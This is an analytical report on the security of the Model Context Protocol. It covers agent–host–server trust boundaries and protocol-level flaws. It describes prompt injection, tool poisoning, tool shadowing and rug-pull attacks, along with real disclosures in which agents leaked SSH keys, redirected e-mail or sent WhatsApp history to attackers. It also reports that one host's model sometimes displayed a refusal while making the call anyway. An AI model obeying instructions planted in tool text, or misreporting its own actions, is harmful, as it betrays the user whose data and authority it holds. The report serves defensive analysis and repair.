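# Why tool-using AI agents are insecure by default: the design of agent–tool protocols

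## How agents reach their tools, and what counts as a flaw in the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. A large language model on its own only turns input into output, so an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps) needs other software to read a file, search a mailbox or change a database record. MCP defines the format of the messages between that software and the application that runs the model. Much of the security trouble around MCP arises because this arrangement also puts text from strangers into the agent's input, while the agent often acts with its user's authority.

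Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, when developers still wrote a separate connector for nearly every pairing of application and data source. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

Each revision of the Model Context Protocol specification is named by its date. There have been five: 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and the current one, 2026-07-28. According to modelcontextprotocol.info's *Model Context Protocol Specification*, the June 2025 revision let servers ask the user for information in the middle of a task, and the November 2025 revision added experimental support for long-running jobs. The next revision should arrive on March 30, 2027, according to a November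 post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

On the day of the July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits, the libraries developers use to build MCP programs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a lower figure, over 400 million, and a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Claude's directory, which lists more than 950 servers and has millions of daily users, is a better sign of ordinary use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, most enterprises were still running the 2025-11-25 revision when the new one came out, so both matter in practice.

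### Host, client, server and context

MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or code editor. It holds the model and controls what the model sees and which calls go out. The server is a program, on the user's machine or elsewhere, that offers tools. The client is a part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with one server, so the host runs a separate client for each server.

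Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) explains this split. The maintainers want servers to be very easy to build, so they give the host the difficult duties of handling permissions, consent, and security policy, and of merging material from all the servers. They also want to prevent any server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into another server.

The model works from a single text, called the context, which merges the user's requests, the tool definitions and the results the tools return.

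Suppose a programmer maintains a public software project and connects an assistant to her mailbox, a private file store and the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can report a bug. The file store's server is a small program on her laptop, and the other two servers run on their providers' machines. She asks the assistant which of this week's new issues her private design notes already answer.

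Under the 2026-07-28 revision, each client begins the exchange by sending its server a `tools/list` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the reply. For each tool, the server gives a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. It may add annotations, fields in which the server labels its own tool, for example as read-only. The reply also includes how long the client may keep the list before asking again (five minutes in the specification's example). The list may vary with the caller's permissions but not between connections.

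The host then puts the definitions into the context. It can first convert them into the format its model uses, and AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* illustrates this step with a published adapter. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so if the mailbox and the file store both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, usually by adding a prefix.

The model then receives the programmer's question with all the definitions and proposes a call to the tracker's tool for listing issues, with this week's dates as arguments. This proposal is structured output, and nothing has happened outside the host yet. The host may show the proposal to the programmer, refuse it or send it on. If the host accepts it, the client sends the tracker's server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

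The server runs the call and returns a result, normally text, which the host adds to the context. (If the server needs more information, it can return a question instead, and the client repeats the call with the reply attached.) The model reads the issues, proposes a search of the file store, receives passages from the private notes in the same way, and writes its answer.

The standard covers only the traffic between client and server, not how the host arranges the context or how the model turns that context into a proposed call.

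Before July 2026, the exchange began with a handshake between client and server, and the server could issue a session identifier that later requests had to carry. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of both. Every request now contains everything a server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer, and the operator of a large service no longer has to route a user's requests to one particular machine. Servers can also no longer initiate requests to clients and can ask for input only in reply to a client's request. The maintainers deprecated several older features, including sampling, which let a server obtain output from the host's model, but these will keep working for at least twelve months.

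### Trust boundaries in the example

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. The programmer's assistant has six such points with only three servers.

| From | To | What crosses | Why the receiver needs caution |
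|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Host and model | Tool definitions | Whoever runs the server writes them, and the model reads them |
| Outsiders, through a server | Context | E-mails, issues, comments | Anyone can write to the mailbox or the tracker |
| Model | Host | A proposed call | The model may be acting on an outsider's text |
| Host | Server | Arguments of a call | They may contain private material from another server |
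| Server | The service behind it | A request with the user's credentials | The service sees whose authority the request carries, not who wanted it |
| Host | Local server program | A command to start it | The program can run with the user's own rights on the laptop |

In the second row, unlike the others, every party to the protocol may be honest. The tracker's operator runs a sound server, the host is a reputable product, and the hostile text comes from a member of the public who used the tracker for its normal purpose.

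### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the example, a stranger could write an issue containing instructions meant for the assistant rather than the programmer. An attacker who runs a server can instead put such text into a tool definition, which researchers call tool poisoning. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), describes how an injection can also travel down a chain of agents, when one agent's output reaches another that misreads it as a prompt.

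Databases had a related problem and largely solved it. A program can send a database a command with blanks in it and send the values separately. The database will never run a value as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equivalent protection. Vendors label which parts of the context come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train models to give the user's part priority. But the labels are also input, and they only make some outputs more likely than others. No separate component reads them and blocks actions prompted by the wrong part of the context.

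A second difficulty would remain even with better marking, because whether a sentence is an instruction or data often depends on what the user wants. The programmer may ask the assistant to follow the steps in a bug report and see whether the fault appears. She then wants it to follow a stranger's instructions, but only as far as needed to reproduce the bug, and where that limit falls is a matter of interpretation. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safer but much less useful.

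This weakness predates MCP. Since 2023 model vendors have offered function calling, in which a developer sends the model a list of functions, the model replies with a structured call, and the developer's own code runs it. Function calling connects the host to the model, MCP connects the host to tools, and many hosts use both. With plain function calling, the application's developer usually writes the tool definitions and the code behind them, whereas with MCP a third party can write both and change them later. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects an agent to another agent, which uses its own model to carry out a whole task. The first agent's model still has to read the text that the second agent returns, so A2A has the same weakness.

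### Enforced, or left to the model

A protection is *enforced* if software outside the model guarantees it whatever the model outputs. For example, if the programmer's credentials only allow reading issues and the tracker checks them, no wording in an issue can make the assistant delete one. A protection is *left to model judgement* if it depends on the model noticing a harmful instruction and declining to follow it. Confirmation dialogs fall in between, because the software can enforce the pause but a person makes the decision, and may be less careful after many similar requests.

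The rules MCP enforces are mostly about the form of messages. Under the 2026-07-28 version of the specification, a server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities, and it must validate the arguments of a call. These checks catch malformed messages, but they can't catch a well-formed call that nobody using the agent wanted. For example, a call that e-mails a paragraph of private notes to a stranger has the recipient, subject and body that the schema requires. The server receives the same message whether the programmer asked for it or somebody else's text prompted it.

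The Model Context Protocol specification uses capitalized words to mark how binding its rules are. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason and still comply. The page on tools states that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, and that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. It also leaves the choice of user interface open. The specification's front page sounds stricter, stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and under the same page's rules such words are binding only in capitals.

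The front pages for the stateful and stateless versions of the Model Context Protocol both include the concession that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Implementers SHOULD therefore build consent flows, access controls and data protections themselves. This is a fair description of what a message format can do. A server cannot check whether the host displayed a dialog, and a host cannot see how a remote server treats the data it receives.

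### Insecure by default

Here, a standard is insecure by default if an implementation that meets every MUST and adds nothing more is exposed to attack. A host can comply with the 2026-07-28 version while putting all tool definitions and results into the context and sending out each call as soon as the model proposes it. In the programmer's case, such a host would give one model access to a stranger's issue, her private notes and a tool for sending mail, and only the model's judgement would prevent text in the issue from causing it to send mail.

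The specification does contain normative security requirements, although Mohiuddin makes the stronger claim, in an Internet-Draft, that it has none. (Any individual may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force.) The specification's page on tools requires servers to validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. It also requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. These rules are weak because the tools page gives no test for telling a sanitized bug report in English from an unsanitized one. "Sanitize" has a settled meaning for program code that might slip into a web page, but a model can also act on ordinary prose, and it is hard to see what the test for prose would be.

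The design is defensible because a minimal protocol lets hosts develop their own protections and improve them faster than a standards body could. The architecture also explicitly assigns enforcement to the host. Web browsers developed many of their defences in a similar way, on top of a protocol that lacked them. But each host must implement its protections correctly on its own, and a user who installs a new host can't tell from the word "compliant" whether it has.

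### Protocol flaw or implementation bug

The fix for a vulnerability in an MCP product depends on whether the fault lies in the product or in the standard. The test is to imagine a new implementation that follows every MUST in the specification and does nothing more. If it would have the same vulnerability, the flaw is in the protocol, and a lasting repair means changing the standard, because patching one product leaves all the others exposed. If a compliant implementation can avoid the vulnerability, it is an implementation bug that the product's maintainer can fix. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes much the same distinction, separating guidance for today's implementations from areas where the protocol may need to evolve.

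CVE-2025-49596, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is clearly an implementation bug. It affected MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their servers. According to the NSA, the Inspector accepted unverified inputs, and an attacker could run code through it by sending crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem without requiring changes to the specification or any other MCP product.

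One flaw in the protocol is that it does not verify the names servers give themselves. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a server SHOULD attach its name and version to every result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes that the sender reports these details itself and that the protocol does not verify them. Any server can therefore claim the name of the programmer's mail provider in a message that compliant hosts will receive as well-formed. The maintainers rightly advise implementers not to rely on the names for security decisions, but no patch to a single server can make the names trustworthy. Flaws of this kind can be fixed by changing the standard. The July revision, for example, fixed a mix-up between the servers that grant access by requiring clients to check the issuer's identity whenever the reply includes it.

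Prompt injection through tool results is harder to classify, but by the test it is at least partly a protocol flaw. A result may carry annotations about its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but the standard has no annotation for who wrote the text or how far to trust them. A comment by the programmer and a comment by a stranger can therefore reach her host as the same kind of text. A fix to MCP could add the missing labels, but they would protect her only if some component acted on them. The confusion itself arises in the model, and would arise equally if the same comment came through a vendor's function-calling interface. Servers on the user's own machine raise a different dispute, over whether a standard is at fault when a host uses it to start a program that does harm.

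The NSA's overall assessment is close to the maintainers' own concession. It describes MCP's security as uneven and "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The agency found that many implementations omit authentication and that the protocol gives the parties no way to exchange role-based permissions. It also found that messages rely on the connection's encryption and are not signed, and that logging is mostly left to the implementer. It advises organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool comes from a vetted source, and to run tools in isolation with only the permissions they need.

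The agency wrote in May 2026 and cited the 2025-11-25 revision, so some of its complaints are out of date since the July redesign. It objected to weak protection of sessions, which the protocol no longer has. It also objected that MCP reverses the usual pattern by letting servers query clients, but servers can now do this only in response to a request. Akamai, which sells security services, counts the end of session hijacking and of unsolicited server prompts among the gains, but warns that applications now manage state themselves, which creates new opportunities for abuse. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* likewise describes critical duties shifting from the protocol to developers and operators.

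A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model has to pass it back as an argument in the next call. The session mechanism used to carry this information, but it now sits in the model's context alongside output from other tools. The maintainers advise servers with authenticated users to check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket. They mark this advice as non-normative, although servers MUST implement proper access controls.

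## Tool descriptions that the model reads as instructions

A server can influence the model before the user asks for anything, because the host normally fetches the tool definitions when it connects and puts them into the context. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a definition may also include a title and icons for the host to display, and every argument in the input schema can have its own description, which the model reads too. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends that names stay within 128 characters and avoid spaces and most punctuation, but it sets no limit on the length or content of a description.

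The same page calls the description human-readable, but many users never see it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four hosts: the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, the editor extension Cline, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. They found a simple display, which lists each server's name, its connection status and a switch to turn it off, and a complete display, which adds the tools with their descriptions and arguments. Both displays are part of the list of configured servers, so users don't see them during a conversation.

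### Why the description has to be prose

The model cannot inspect the code behind a tool. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) points out that it relies entirely on the descriptions when it picks one. MCP's designers intended this. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them on its own, based on what the user seems to need. The programmer's mailbox and file store might both offer a search tool that takes a single text string. Their schemas would then be identical, and the model could tell only from the descriptions which one covers her design notes.

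A good description often also gives the model advice. An honest author may write that another tool on the same server suits text files better. The specification recommends that a server that keeps shopping baskets state in a description how long they last, so that the model can take this into account. A host therefore can't strip out everything that affects the model's behaviour, because the field is meant to affect it. The format has no way to confine that effect to the tool being described.

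Suppose the programmer connects a fourth server, which converts between time zones and is run by a company she has never dealt with. Its tool description joins the others in the context. When she asks about this week's issues, the model also reads the time-zone company's text, even though her question is unrelated. A tool's result reaches the model only after the tool is called, whereas its description is there from the start.

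### The disclosures of April 2025

The security company Invariant Labs named this problem tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers connected Cursor to a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions meant for the model. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and a configuration file that can hold passwords for other MCP servers, then sent both to the malicious server in an extra argument. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog hid the contents of that argument even when expanded, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

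Invariant's researchers then connected Cursor to two servers, a legitimate one for sending e-mail and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained text about the mail tool. Cursor's agent sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named someone else. The attack could work without a call to the addition tool, so the visible log could show only calls to the legitimate server.

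Security researchers call this effect tool shadowing. Li and Gao later tested it on their four hosts with up to three models each, running every pairing five times. It succeeded in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. All the hosts except Cline collapsed the details of a call by default, so their users saw only that an e-mail had been sent.

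*Jumping the line*, a post that the security firm Trail of Bits published in the same month, explains how a malicious tool description can get around both controls that MCP's safety principles rely on. The user is supposed to approve each call, and the host is supposed to keep each server on a separate connection. But a description takes effect without a call, and the malicious server doesn't need to contact an honest one if the same model reads the malicious server's text and calls the honest server's tools. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a description that altered the shell commands the model wrote, even for tasks that did not involve the malicious server's own tool. Claude Desktop was among the applications in which the attack worked.

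The altered command is still a call that a user can read and refuse, so Trail of Bits somewhat overstates the case when it concludes that such a server can bypass approval completely. The firm argues more convincingly that this protection is weak in practice, because many editors let users turn approval off and people tend to ask assistants about subjects they don't know well. A description could also cause harm without any suspicious call for the user to review, by leading the model to write code with a subtle weakness or to leave a security warning out of its summary.

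### When two tools share a name

A tool description works by influencing the model's choice, but a duplicate tool name can send a call to the wrong server even when the model chooses correctly. Li and Gao set up two servers with mail tools of the same name and compared the model's logged output with the call that Cursor then made. Cursor had prefixed each tool's name with its server's name, and the model's output included the prefix. But Cursor ignored the prefix when making the call and ran whichever tool came first in its list, which followed the order of the user's configuration file.

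*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies such cases as merge errors. Each server's list is fine on its own, and the ambiguity appears only when a host combines several. (Confusingly, the paper also uses "shadowing" for a less trusted server that offers a tool under a name a more trusted one already uses.) An honest server cannot see the other lists, so only the host can detect or prevent the collision.

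The 2026-07-28 revision recommends telling such tools apart (a SHOULD) but doesn't require it. Two servers may give themselves the same name, so a host needs its own identifier for each server, such as the server's entry in the user's configuration.

### Seven hosts against four attacks

In November 2025, seven months after Invariant's disclosure, researchers at the New York Institute of Technology tested how far seven products had addressed the problem. They published the results the following March in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The products were Claude Desktop, Cursor, Cline, the editor extension Continue, the terminal programs Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and Langflow, an application for building agents. The paper calls them clients, though each is a complete host.

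For each test, the researchers ran a malicious server on their own machine, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and watched what the host did. They used poisoned descriptions to attempt four attacks: reading private files, making a logging tool run before every other tool and record the user's requests, producing a link that hid its destination, and downloading and running a script. They rated a result safe if the host or its model prevented the attack, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it finished undetected.

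| Host | Model listed | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
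| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cursor | Several, on default settings | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Sixteen of the 28 results were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Huang and colleagues conclude that differences in how clients validate descriptions mattered a great deal, and that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their best evidence is that Cline warned the user that it had found an injection and explained the danger, while Cursor read the private files without any warning.

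But the paper's data support a weaker conclusion. It presents every host except Gemini CLI as running the same model, but its list of set-ups, which the table follows, shows that Cursor and Cline each ran more than one. All five unsafe results come from those two hosts. Among the three hosts that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, results varied between safe and partial. So with the model held fixed, the host made a modest difference.

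Validation can't explain much of that difference either, because none of those three hosts checked descriptions at all. Of all seven hosts, only Cline and Gemini CLI made even partial checks. Many of the safe results were refusals by the model, including, according to the paper, Cline's refusal to read the private files. Other results depended on how the host displays links. The two terminal programs were safe from disguised links because they can't show a link that hides its address, and Continue was rated partial because it reveals the address when the user hovers over the link.

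A much larger test in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models on eleven frameworks (the code libraries developers use to build hosts) and, for comparison, on a bare model interface. They also read the frameworks' code and found that none of them deliberately checks descriptions. In nine of the twelve set-ups, between 23 and 26 per cent of attacks succeeded, and differences between models accounted for most of the variation in the study. For a single model, though, the success rate typically varied by about ten percentage points across those nine set-ups. The highest overall rate was 34 per cent, for smolagents, a framework that presents tools to the model as pieces of program code. Host software can evidently affect whether an attack succeeds even when nobody designed it as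 a defence.

### What the repairs guarantee

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full tool description. If the host also reveals invisible characters, users can read the same description as the model. But they may not read it, since several servers with dozens of tools between them may supply many pages. Users who do read it will only catch text that looks wrong. A carefully worded malicious description resembles the operating advice in honest ones, and a user would have to know how the tool works to notice that the advice is false.

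Showing users the arguments of each call protects better against data theft, because the attacker's address or the contents of a private key appear there even if the tool's description looked innocent. The 2026-07-28 revision says that hosts SHOULD do this. However, the layout of the dialog can weaken this protection. According to Huang and colleagues, Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full and could approve a call without doing so.

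A scanner can check tool descriptions so that users don't have to read them. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced one ten days after the original disclosure. A pattern scanner guarantees only that a description matching one of its patterns never reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. Some of the other 25 carried their instructions in tool results, which a description scanner doesn't check, and others read like ordinary policy or were in another language. The scanner also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, six of them for legitimate mentions of another tool on the same server.

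A real attacker would probably do better than those 25, since anyone can run a public scanner on a draft and revise it until it passes. A scanner built on a second language model could detect paraphrases, but the protection would again depend on a model's judgement.

Scanning tool descriptions in a public registry before anyone installs the server would help, but the official MCP registry does not hold them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the record format has no place for them. Kraishan had to recover definitions from the servers' source code, which is impossible when a remote server's operator keeps the code private. Kraishan's scanner also needed an exception for defensive wording, since a sentence warning the model not to obey embedded instructions looks much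 like an attack. Li and Gao scanned servers from four other public registries and found suspicious or vulnerable descriptions on just 18 servers. Poisoned descriptions therefore seem to be rare in public listings, although a scan counts only the ones it detects.

The protocol itself could restrict the format of descriptions. MCP already has one rule of this kind. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a server can ask for an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, and a client that connects over HTTP MUST drop any tool whose header name contains illegal characters. This works because a program can check whether a header name is well formed. A program can limit description length just as easily, but an attack can be short. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, a 500-character limit stopped two scenarios, both of which the phrase check had already caught.

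Replacing the prose with a fixed list of capabilities would guarantee more, because no sentence written by the server's author would reach the model through that field. But a fixed list can't describe a kind of tool that its designers did not foresee, and it would give the model little help in choosing between two search tools. *TRUSTDESC* proposes keeping the prose but replacing the author's description with a newly generated, trusted one. An organisation could do the same by hand for a short list of approved tools. This is the most promising repair to the description itself, because the attacker's wording never reaches the model. However, whoever writes the replacement has to know what the tool does, and a remote server does not expose its code.

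Giving each server its own namespace solves a different problem. It prevents a call meant for one server from going to another, if the host attaches its own identifier to every tool and checks it when making the call. A host can also reject tools with duplicate names. The framework Pydantic AI does this, and before any model saw them, it blocked all 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded 17 per cent of the time overall, compared with 23 per cent across the whole study.

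Neither measure stops the model from choosing the wrong tool. In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Wu and Chen (2025) offered three hosts a malicious tool whose name was almost identical to a genuine one, and all three chose the malicious tool every time. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a tool was more likely to be selected if its description claimed priority over others, even when it worked less well. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) note in *ETDI* that if an attacker copies a tool's name, description and schema exactly, neither the user nor the model can tell the copy from the original, because MCP gives them no way to verify where a tool came from. Namespaces don't prevent shadowing either, since the attack in Invariant's experiment worked even though the mail tool already had a prefix.

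### Is a malicious server the user's mistake?

Several vendors regard tool poisoning as a problem for whoever installed the server. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports on tool poisoning and related weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a server as they would any outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. This position seems reasonable, because anyone who installs a malicious program has always had to expect harm from it.

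The usual reply is that ordinary software affects other programs only when it runs, whereas a description takes effect as soon as the host loads it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) overstates this difference when it says that tool poisoning has no analogue in traditional software. Some package managers run a package's installation script as soon as it arrives, and a browser extension can start altering web pages as soon as the user enables it. A local MCP server is also a program, which the host has to start to obtain the definitions. Unless something confines it, a malicious server can read the user's SSH key directly, without having to trick a model. In that case, the vendors are right that installing the server was the decisive error.

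Their argument is much weaker for remote servers. The time-zone company has no access to the programmer's laptop or mailbox, and she has agreed only to send it times to convert. But its tool description gives the company influence over an agent that can read her notes and send her mail. A web browser prevents this kind of access, because a page open in one tab cannot read her mail in another. So the important difference from ordinary software is how much a description can influence, more than when it takes effect. The same applies to a local server in a sandbox, since the sandbox restricts what the program does on the laptop but not the text it sends to the host.

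The user is also hard to blame, because she has few ways to check a tool's description. She can't look it up in the official registry, and her host may not show it to her after installation. Choosing a reputable listing doesn't fully protect her either. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts. Anyone could register those account names again and publish a different server at the same address. Even if the server is safe when she installs it, its operator can change the description later.

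## What an approval covers when a tool can change

A server can return different tool definitions each time a client sends `tools/list`. If the programmer approved the time-zone company's tool on Monday, she approved the text her host had fetched by then, but the model may read different text on Tuesday.

On Monday she adds the server to her host's configuration. The first time the model proposes a conversion, the host displays the call, and she chooses to allow the tool from now on. What the host saves then determines what her approval covers, and some hosts save little more than the tool's name. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined the source code of the editor VS Code and found that the editor derives a tool's identifier from its name, so an approval survives any change that leaves the name the same. Claude Code's documentation also describes permission rules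 that match tool names.

On Tuesday the company rewrites the description. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, a client can opt in to change notices by opening a long-lived stream, and an honest server then sends a notice. A dishonest server can withhold it without the client detecting the omission. Either way, the client eventually requests the tool list again, for instance when the host restarts, and the host replaces the old description with the new one. The tool's name hasn't changed since Monday, so the next call goes out under Monday's approval.

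Even when a server announces that its tools have changed, the notice makes little difference if the host only reloads the list. Ameur and colleagues built a server whose file-reading tool lost a restriction mid-session and gained an argument for a web address, while its name and description stayed the same. The server sent the notice. They surveyed eight products, running four against this server and judging the others from source code or documentation. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. They could not determine from the documentation what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, would do.

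### Cache lifetimes and a fixed order

The July revision added two features that could be mistaken for guarantees that a tool will stay the same. The first is a lifetime for every tool list, given in a field called `ttlMs`, which Model Context Protocol's changelog calls a "freshness hint". A companion field, `cacheScope`, indicates whether an intermediary may store one copy of the list and serve it to several users. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the server declares both values and the client may ignore them. The software kit documented on that page sends a lifetime of zero unless the server's author chooses another.

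A client that honours the lifetime will show the model Monday's tool description a little longer, but the server sets that lifetime, and its next reply may contain anything. The two fields were meant to save traffic. *TTL for list results*, the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced them, presents them as a supplement to change notices that lets clients rely less on those notices.

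The second addition is that servers SHOULD return their tools in the same order every time. The reason in the changelog is again efficiency, because a stable order lets clients cache the list and lets model providers reuse their work on a prompt whose beginning has not changed. A server can still rewrite every description without changing the order. A fixed order makes it easier for a host to compare two whole lists, but the revision does not require hosts to do so.

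### Three approvals that covered too little

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. The researchers connected an agent in Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, whose only tool returned a random fact. The user saw a harmless description at installation. The second time the researchers' server started, it returned a different description that steered the agent's use of the WhatsApp tools, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. Cursor still asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the user had to scroll sideways to see more of the message than a short greeting.

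A host can comply with every MUST in the specification without comparing a tool's new description with the old one, so by the earlier test this is a flaw in the protocol. Hosts can fix it without waiting for the standard to change. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that hosts should alert users if a description ever changes.

CVE-2025-54136 was an implementation bug in Cursor. Cursor reads a project's MCP settings from a file that team members often share through a code repository. Each entry in the file has a name and a command that starts a local server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked for approval of a new entry but afterwards checked only its name. Anyone who could edit the shared file could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless entry and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command every time the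 colleague opened the project, without asking again. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the bug's severity as 7.2 out of 10.

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the vulnerability, but Check Point's tests confirmed that the fix worked. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new approval prompt. The prompt covers the command in the settings file but not the definitions that the server returns once it is running.

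The postmark-mcp package became malicious without needing any change to its description or settings. The package, on the public software registry npm, let an agent send mail through the e-mail service Postmark. According to the security company Koi, the package's developer published fifteen versions that worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that release to 17 September 2025.

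Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. Koi reports that the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and used the same name. He deleted the package from npm when Koi contacted him, but that did not remove it from machines that already had it. It is unclear how many people had mail stolen. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643, and both can be right only if nearly all the downloads fell within about a week. Koi reached its figure of some 300 affected organisations by guessing that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use.

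*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, classes both swapped tool descriptions and altered code as "rug pulls" and attributes both to the lack of integrity checks on tool definitions. The missing checks explain the WhatsApp demonstration but not postmark-mcp, where a check on the definition would have found nothing wrong. A repair would have to examine the code to stop an attack like postmark-mcp.

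### Storing a fingerprint of the definition

The simplest repair, which developers call pinning, is to make the approval cover the text of the tool's definition. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a cryptographic hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, and stores it with the approval. The host computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list. If the hash has changed, the host withholds the tool from the model and asks the user about the new version. The 2026-07-28 revision does not include pinning, so each host has to add it.

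Pinning protects only the fields that go into the hash. Ameur and colleagues found that Invariant's scanner, mcp-scan, hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when a tool gained new arguments. Version 0.4.6 of the scanner dropped pinning. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between hosts and servers, hashes the description and the input schema. Vercel's AI software kit reports changed definitions only if the developer turns the feature on.

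A change to a tool's schema can matter as much as a change to its description. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the command interpreter. The change was backward compatible, since every old call still worked. But if a user had written rules about permitted commands, those rules were written for one interpreter, and the agent could now choose another.

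The objection to pinning is that servers change constantly. Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and counted how often different rules would have triggered a prompt about a tool the user already had.

| Rule | Questions asked | Changes to definitions that pass without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | None |
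| Ask if the input schema changes | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| Ask if the schema permits anything it did not permit before (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New descriptions; schemas that only became stricter |
| Ask if calls that used to work would now fail | 617 | New descriptions; 412 schema changes that permit something new |

Ameur and colleagues propose a rule called SchemaCaps, which compares the sets of arguments that the old and new schemas accept. The host asks for approval again if the new set contains anything the old one did not, or if the comparison is inconclusive. This rule triggers barely more requests than the compatibility rule and catches the changes that rule misses. But it ignores descriptions by design, so it would not have flagged the change in the WhatsApp demonstration. To protect against both kinds of change, a host would also have to ask about the 807 changes to descriptions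 and titles, bringing the total above 1,400 requests.

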